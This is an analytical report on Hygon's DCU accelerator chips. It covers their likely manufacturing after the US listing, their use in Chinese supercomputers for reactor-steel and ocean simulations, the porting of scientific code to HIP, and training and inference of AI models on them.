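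Somebody has almost certainly been making advanced chips for Hygon since the rule took effect, because its later sales are too large for an old stockpile to explain. At the end of 2023 the company held about 1.1 billion yuan of inventory and had paid for a further 2.4 billion. Over the next two years, the products it sold cost it 9.4 billion yuan, and its inventory grew by another 5.3 billion. Some of that money went on memory, packaging and less advanced CPUs, but the gap is still very large.

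A Chinese foundry is the most plausible candidate, and SMIC was the only one known to be making 7 nm chips in large numbers in 2023, when Huawei used them in a phone. Shensuan-2 may therefore have moved from one foundry to another, or it may have been made at SMIC from the start. This inference from dates and accounts is stronger for Hygon's products as a whole than for Shensuan-2, whose share of those later sales is unknown.

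Hygon claims to have built an entirely Chinese supply chain for packaging, the step in which finished chips are mounted and connected. The claim does not cover making the wafers.

### Did the listing push Hygon forward or hold it back?

Hygon says its own engineers continued the work after AMD left. The dates support part of this. Work on Shensuan-2 began about seven months after the designation, so Hygon designed it without AMD's technical services, although it could still use what AMD had already supplied. Figures in Hygon's listing document also imply that its research spending rose from about 865 million yuan in 2019 to about 1,585 million in 2021.

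Even without the listing, Hygon would probably have had to design the successor to Shensuan-1 largely by itself. Su had already ruled out licensing AMD's next CPU design, and there is no sign that AMD had promised Hygon a second GPU. The listing removed the advice Hygon might have received on the design. Research spending would also have grown without the listing, because Hygon was a young company whose revenue rose sixfold between 2019 and 2021.

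It is no easier to prove that the listing delayed the chips. Shensuan-2 took a little over three and a half years from project start to release, and Shensuan-1 took about three, but only the year Shensuan-1 started is known, so the two may have taken equally long. Shensuan-2 was released about two years after Shensuan-1 first went on sale, roughly the same gap as between AMD's MI60 and MI100.

The designation could have held Hygon back even if its pace of development stayed similar. Without it, Hygon might have finished Shensuan-2 sooner, with AMD's help and up-to-date tools, or used a newer manufacturing process. The dates when Hygon sent each design to a foundry and received working chips would help separate slow design from slow manufacturing, but Hygon has not published them.

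The evidence that Hygon has been constrained is stronger for manufacturing than for design. Hygon kept producing new chips after AMD left, and its revenue kept growing. But since October 2022 it has been unable to order openly from the world's best foundries, and it has spent billions of yuan on inventory and advance payments, partly to protect itself against losing its current suppliers.

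## What have the chips been used for in supercomputing and AI?

Most published work on the DCU is about scientific simulation, much of it run on ORISE, a supercomputer with about 28,000 of the accelerators. There is much less evidence of AI training, and the most detailed account describes a small image generator trained on 224 cards. Even the supercomputer results need to be interpreted with some care, because ORISE and an earlier Sugon prototype appear to have been running before Hygon recorded its first DCU sale.

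### The 2018 prototype

In 2018 China installed three prototypes for its planned exascale supercomputers, one of them built by Sugon. *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes* (Feldman, 2018) describes the Sugon machine, drawing on a talk by Qian Depei, chief scientist of the national supercomputing project. Each of its 512 nodes, or servers, had two Hygon CPUs and two Hygon accelerators called DCUs. Only half of the DCUs were in use at that point.

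TOP500 (2018), the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists the machine as PreE and its accelerator as a "Deep Computing Processor". *2018 年中国高性能计算机性能 TOP100 排行榜* (孙, 袁 and colleagues, October 2018), a Chinese ranking, more specifically lists 512 "Hygon DCU".

Both rankings use Linpack, a test that solves a large set of linear equations in FP64. PreE scored 2,274 teraflops in the Chinese list and 4,325 in the TOP500 list a month later, about the gain you would expect from switching on the other half of its DCUs. The second score ranked it 38th in the world. Its efficiency was 11.4 gigaflops per watt, while Qian's target for a full exascale machine was 30.

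The Chinese list also gives a clue to the accelerator's design. It adds an accelerator's processing blocks to the number of CPU cores, as its entry for a JD.com machine with 480 Nvidia V100s shows. PreE has 65,536 cores by this count:

- 1,024 CPUs × 32 cores = 32,768
- 65,536 − 32,768 = 32,768, or 64 for each of the 512 DCUs

AMD's MI60 also has 64 compute units, and the DCU's speed is consistent with the MI60's design. PreE's peak in the Chinese list was 3,198 teraflops, of which the CPUs would have supplied about 524. That leaves 5.2 teraflops for each DCU, which a chip like the MI60 would reach at about 1.3 GHz.

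Hygon is unlikely to have designed this chip itself, because work on Shensuan-1 started only in 2018 and a processor of this size takes years to design and manufacture. PreE more likely used early samples of AMD's chip under Hygon's name, although neither ranking lists their manufacturer.

Qian had earlier said the goal was 15 teraflops per DCU for the full machine, which China hoped to have running in 2020. Shensuan-1 reaches about half of that. Shensuan-2 would come close to the goal if it doubled Shensuan-1's FP64 speed, but it did not come out until 2023.

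### ORISE and its accelerators

*Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ORISE as 7,086 nodes joined by a network that carries 200 gigabits a second. Each node has one 32-core Hygon CPU with 128 GB of memory and four DCUs with 16 GB each. The paper compares the DCU to the MI60, but the MI60 has 32 GB of memory, as does the Shensuan-1 in Hygon's specification.

An earlier paper, *The GPU version of LASG/IAP Climate System Ocean Model version 3 (LICOM3)* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), seems to describe the same machine. The team used a cluster at the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 7,200 nodes, each with a 32-core CPU and four 16 GB accelerators. They call the accelerators "gfx906 AMD GPU cards", after the compiler target of the MI60 and MI50, and programmed them with AMD's ROCm software. If the cluster is ORISE, its DCUs share those chips' instruction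 set and their design is almost certainly AMD's.

It is still unclear who made the cards. The paper came out in May 2021, before Hygon began selling DCUs. Hygon's DCU revenue for all of 2021 was 239 million yuan. Even if all of it came from ORISE's 28,344 cards, that would be only about 8,400 yuan per card, far too little for an accelerator of this class. The cards must have come from AMD or through an arrangement that Hygon did not record as DCU sales.

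The ORISE cards do not quite match any card in AMD's catalogue, either. Wang and colleagues give each one 64 cores, apparently meaning compute units. The MI60 has 64 but comes with 32 GB of memory, while the 16 GB MI50 has 60. This suggests a version made for the Chinese partners. ORISE's results are therefore a good guide to what the Shensuan-1 design can do, but they may not come from the chips that Hygon later sold.

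### Reactor steel and oceans

The largest recent run on ORISE simulated the steel of a nuclear reactor's pressure vessel. Neutrons knock atoms out of place, and over decades the resulting defects make the steel brittle. The usual simulation repeatedly calculates the rate of every possible atomic jump and picks one, so it spends most of its time fetching data. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the jumps instead. This turns most of the work into matrix multiplication, which suits an accelerator much better.

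The simulation divided the steel into 708,600 blocks of about two trillion atoms each, with 100 blocks on each node. In a separate test with a fixed amount of work, the program ran 52 times faster on 7,086 nodes than on 128, a 55-fold increase in nodes, for an efficiency of about 95%. The blocks exchange no data during the simulation, so the test put little demand on the network.

The program reached 80 petaflops, which Han and colleagues describe as 40% of ORISE's FP64 peak. That figure overstates the program's efficiency because it calculated in FP32 and FP16. If ORISE's DCUs handle FP32 at twice the speed of FP64, as the MI60 does, 80 petaflops is about 20% of the FP32 peak and an even smaller share of the FP16 peak.

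Ocean models are a harder test because each patch of water affects its neighbours, so the nodes have to exchange data constantly. Wang and colleagues ran a global model with points about 5 km apart and 55 depth levels on 26,200 accelerators, simulating 2.72 years of ocean per day. Efficiency was low, as using 24 times as many accelerators (9,216 instead of 384) made the model only a little over four times faster.

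The same paper reports that the accelerator version was 42 times faster than the CPU version, but this compares one accelerator with one CPU core. Each node has eight cores per accelerator, so the speedup over using all of a node's cores is probably closer to five times.

In 2024, *A Performance-Portable Kilometer-Scale Global Ocean Model* reported a version with grid points 1 km apart that simulated 1.70 years per day on two-thirds of ORISE, with an efficiency of 55.6%. The same model simulated 1.05 years per day on almost all of New Sunway, a Chinese supercomputer with more than seven times ORISE's peak speed. *Kilometer-Scale AI-Powered and Performance-Portable Earth System Model (AP3ESM)* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) later reported 1.98 years per day on 16,085 GPUs, probably ORISE's.

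These ocean results are the best evidence that the DCU design is useful for science. They come from complete models, and the 5 km version gave nearly the same results as the CPU version in a 14-year simulation.

### Moving a program to the DCU

Porting a C++ program from CUDA to HIP often takes little more than changing names in the code. But many scientific programs are written in other languages and take much more work to port.

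*A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting FBPIC, which simulates how a laser pulse accelerates electrons in a plasma, to run on Hygon's BW1000 DCU. The BW1000 is a later model than Shensuan-1 and Shensuan-2, so the paper's timings do not apply to those chips. The programming work is probably similar for the older chips, because the BW1000 also uses Hygon's DTK software.

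FBPIC is written in Python and uses a tool called Numba to turn Python functions into CUDA code while the program runs. Numba's developers had stopped maintaining its version for AMD's software, so the team rewrote the most demanding functions in the part of C++ that CUDA and HIP share. Another Python library, CuPy, compiles these functions for whichever accelerator is present, and users can keep their existing scripts.

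The rewritten program then needed tuning. The DCU runs threads in groups of 64, compared with 32 on Nvidia's GPUs, and it can run fewer groups at once when a function uses too many registers. Changing how the threads were divided into blocks cut the time for a typical step from 149 to 113 milliseconds. On a standard test with a known answer, the largest error was 7.41% of the peak field for both the original program and the DCU version.

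Fan and colleagues timed three problem sizes. The figures are milliseconds per simulation step, so lower is better.

| Grid points | Original on Nvidia V100 | Rewritten, on V100 | Rewritten, on BW1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,452 × 512 | 216 | 164 | 112 |
| 1,226 × 512 | 157 | 109 | 90 |
| 1,226 × 256 | 80 | 52 | 50 |

The BW1000 has more than four times the V100's peak FP64 speed and twice its memory bandwidth. Running the same rewritten program, it was 46% faster than the V100 on the largest problem but only 4% faster on the smallest. This is a modest gain over a chip from 2017, although further tuning might improve it.

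Four DCUs in one node ran the same problem 1.88 times as fast as one DCU, but eight DCUs across two nodes were slightly slower than one because the processes spent over half their time communicating or waiting for each other. The problem was small enough to run on one DCU, and a larger one would give each DCU more work between data exchanges.

The ocean model needed a different kind of rewrite because it was in Fortran, an older language common in climate science. Wang and colleagues translated about 12,000 lines into C and checked that the output was identical to the last bit before converting the C to HIP. Those lines were a quarter of the program but did 95% of its calculation. At the time, HIP could not send data directly between accelerators in different nodes, so the program had to copy it through the CPUs' memory.

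### Training AI models

The clearest published example of AI training is JuZhou 1.0, a model that generates images from Chinese text. According to the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), its developers trained it on 56 Sugon nodes with four K100 AI cards each. Its main network has 385 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than a large language model such as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion.

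The longest stage of training ran for 150,000 steps on all 224 cards and processed 2,688 images per step, or about 400 million in total. That is about 45 passes through a collection of nine million images. A shorter stage on 160 cards then trained the model to produce a picture in four steps instead of 28.

The team had to fix the software before training could work. Some basic operations gave inaccurate results on the DCU, and others lacked a backward pass, the calculation of how each parameter should change to reduce the model's error. The team corrected these problems with Sugon's engineers and tuned the slowest operations for the card. Someone training a standard model on Nvidia's GPUs would rarely have to do this.

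The slower 28-step version scored 0.70 on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their descriptions, compared with 0.55 for SDXL, a widely used and much larger model. So the cards could train a working model, but their efficiency is harder to judge because the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* describes the cluster's throughput as high without giving a figure. The claim to have avoided Nvidia covers only training, as the team ran its comparisons with other models on Nvidia V100s.

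It is not certain that this run used Shensuan-2. The report lists the K100 AI's peak FP16 speed as 196 teraflops, about seven times Shensuan-1's and 63% of the A100's. A chip could hardly gain that much without matrix units. If the K100 AI belongs to the Shensuan-2 generation, as its name suggests, then "more than 100%" greatly understates how much that generation improved for AI training.

There seems to be no equally detailed public account of a large language model trained on either generation. Some customers may have trained one privately, since a broker attributed part of the 2023 growth in DCU sales to Chinese companies building AI models. A run on 224 cards cannot show how well the chips would work in a job that needs thousands, where communication and hardware failures are much bigger problems.

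### Running finished models

Inference, or running a trained model, is easier for a new chip to support than training, because it needs no backward pass and can use a model trained on other hardware. For the reactor-steel simulation, for example, Han and colleagues trained the network on an Nvidia A100 and then ran it on ORISE's DCUs.

In early 2025 Hygon announced that it had adapted DeepSeek's models to the DCU. This means the models run on the chip and give sensible output, but it doesn't show how fast or cheaply they run, or that DeepSeek trained anything on DCUs.

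Memory is one practical limit on running large AI models. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1,340 GB, so it needs at least 21 K100 AI cards with 64 GB each, or 42 Shensuan-1 cards with 32 GB each. Storing the parameters in fewer bits means fewer cards are needed, and DeepSeek's smaller models can fit on a single card.

The K100 AI's large advantage in calculation speed would also help less here than in training. When a model writes for one user at a time, memory bandwidth limits its speed, and the K100 AI's bandwidth is 896 GB/s, slightly below Shensuan-1's 1,024. The newer card might therefore be no faster on a model that fits on both. It would do much better when serving many users at once, because the chip can then use each parameter it reads from memory for several users.

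### Who bought the chips

Related parties such as Sugon accounted for about 66% of Hygon's revenue in 2021, down from 87% in 2019. The 2021 figure covers both CPUs and DCUs, and DCUs made up only about 10% of revenue that year, so related parties' share of DCU sales could have been higher or lower.

Sugon puts the chips into machines that it sells to research centres and companies, so sales to Sugon are not necessarily a sign of weak demand. PreE, the JuZhou cluster and the machine with BW1000 cards were all Sugon systems. But the sales figures do not identify the final users or show how many would have chosen a DCU over an Nvidia GPU if both had been equally easy to buy.

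Hygon's inventory and profit-margin figures imply revenue of about 14 billion yuan in 2025, roughly six times the 2021 total. This revenue includes CPU sales, and Shensuan-3 was on the market by the end of 2025, so the growth cannot be credited to the first two generations of DCU.
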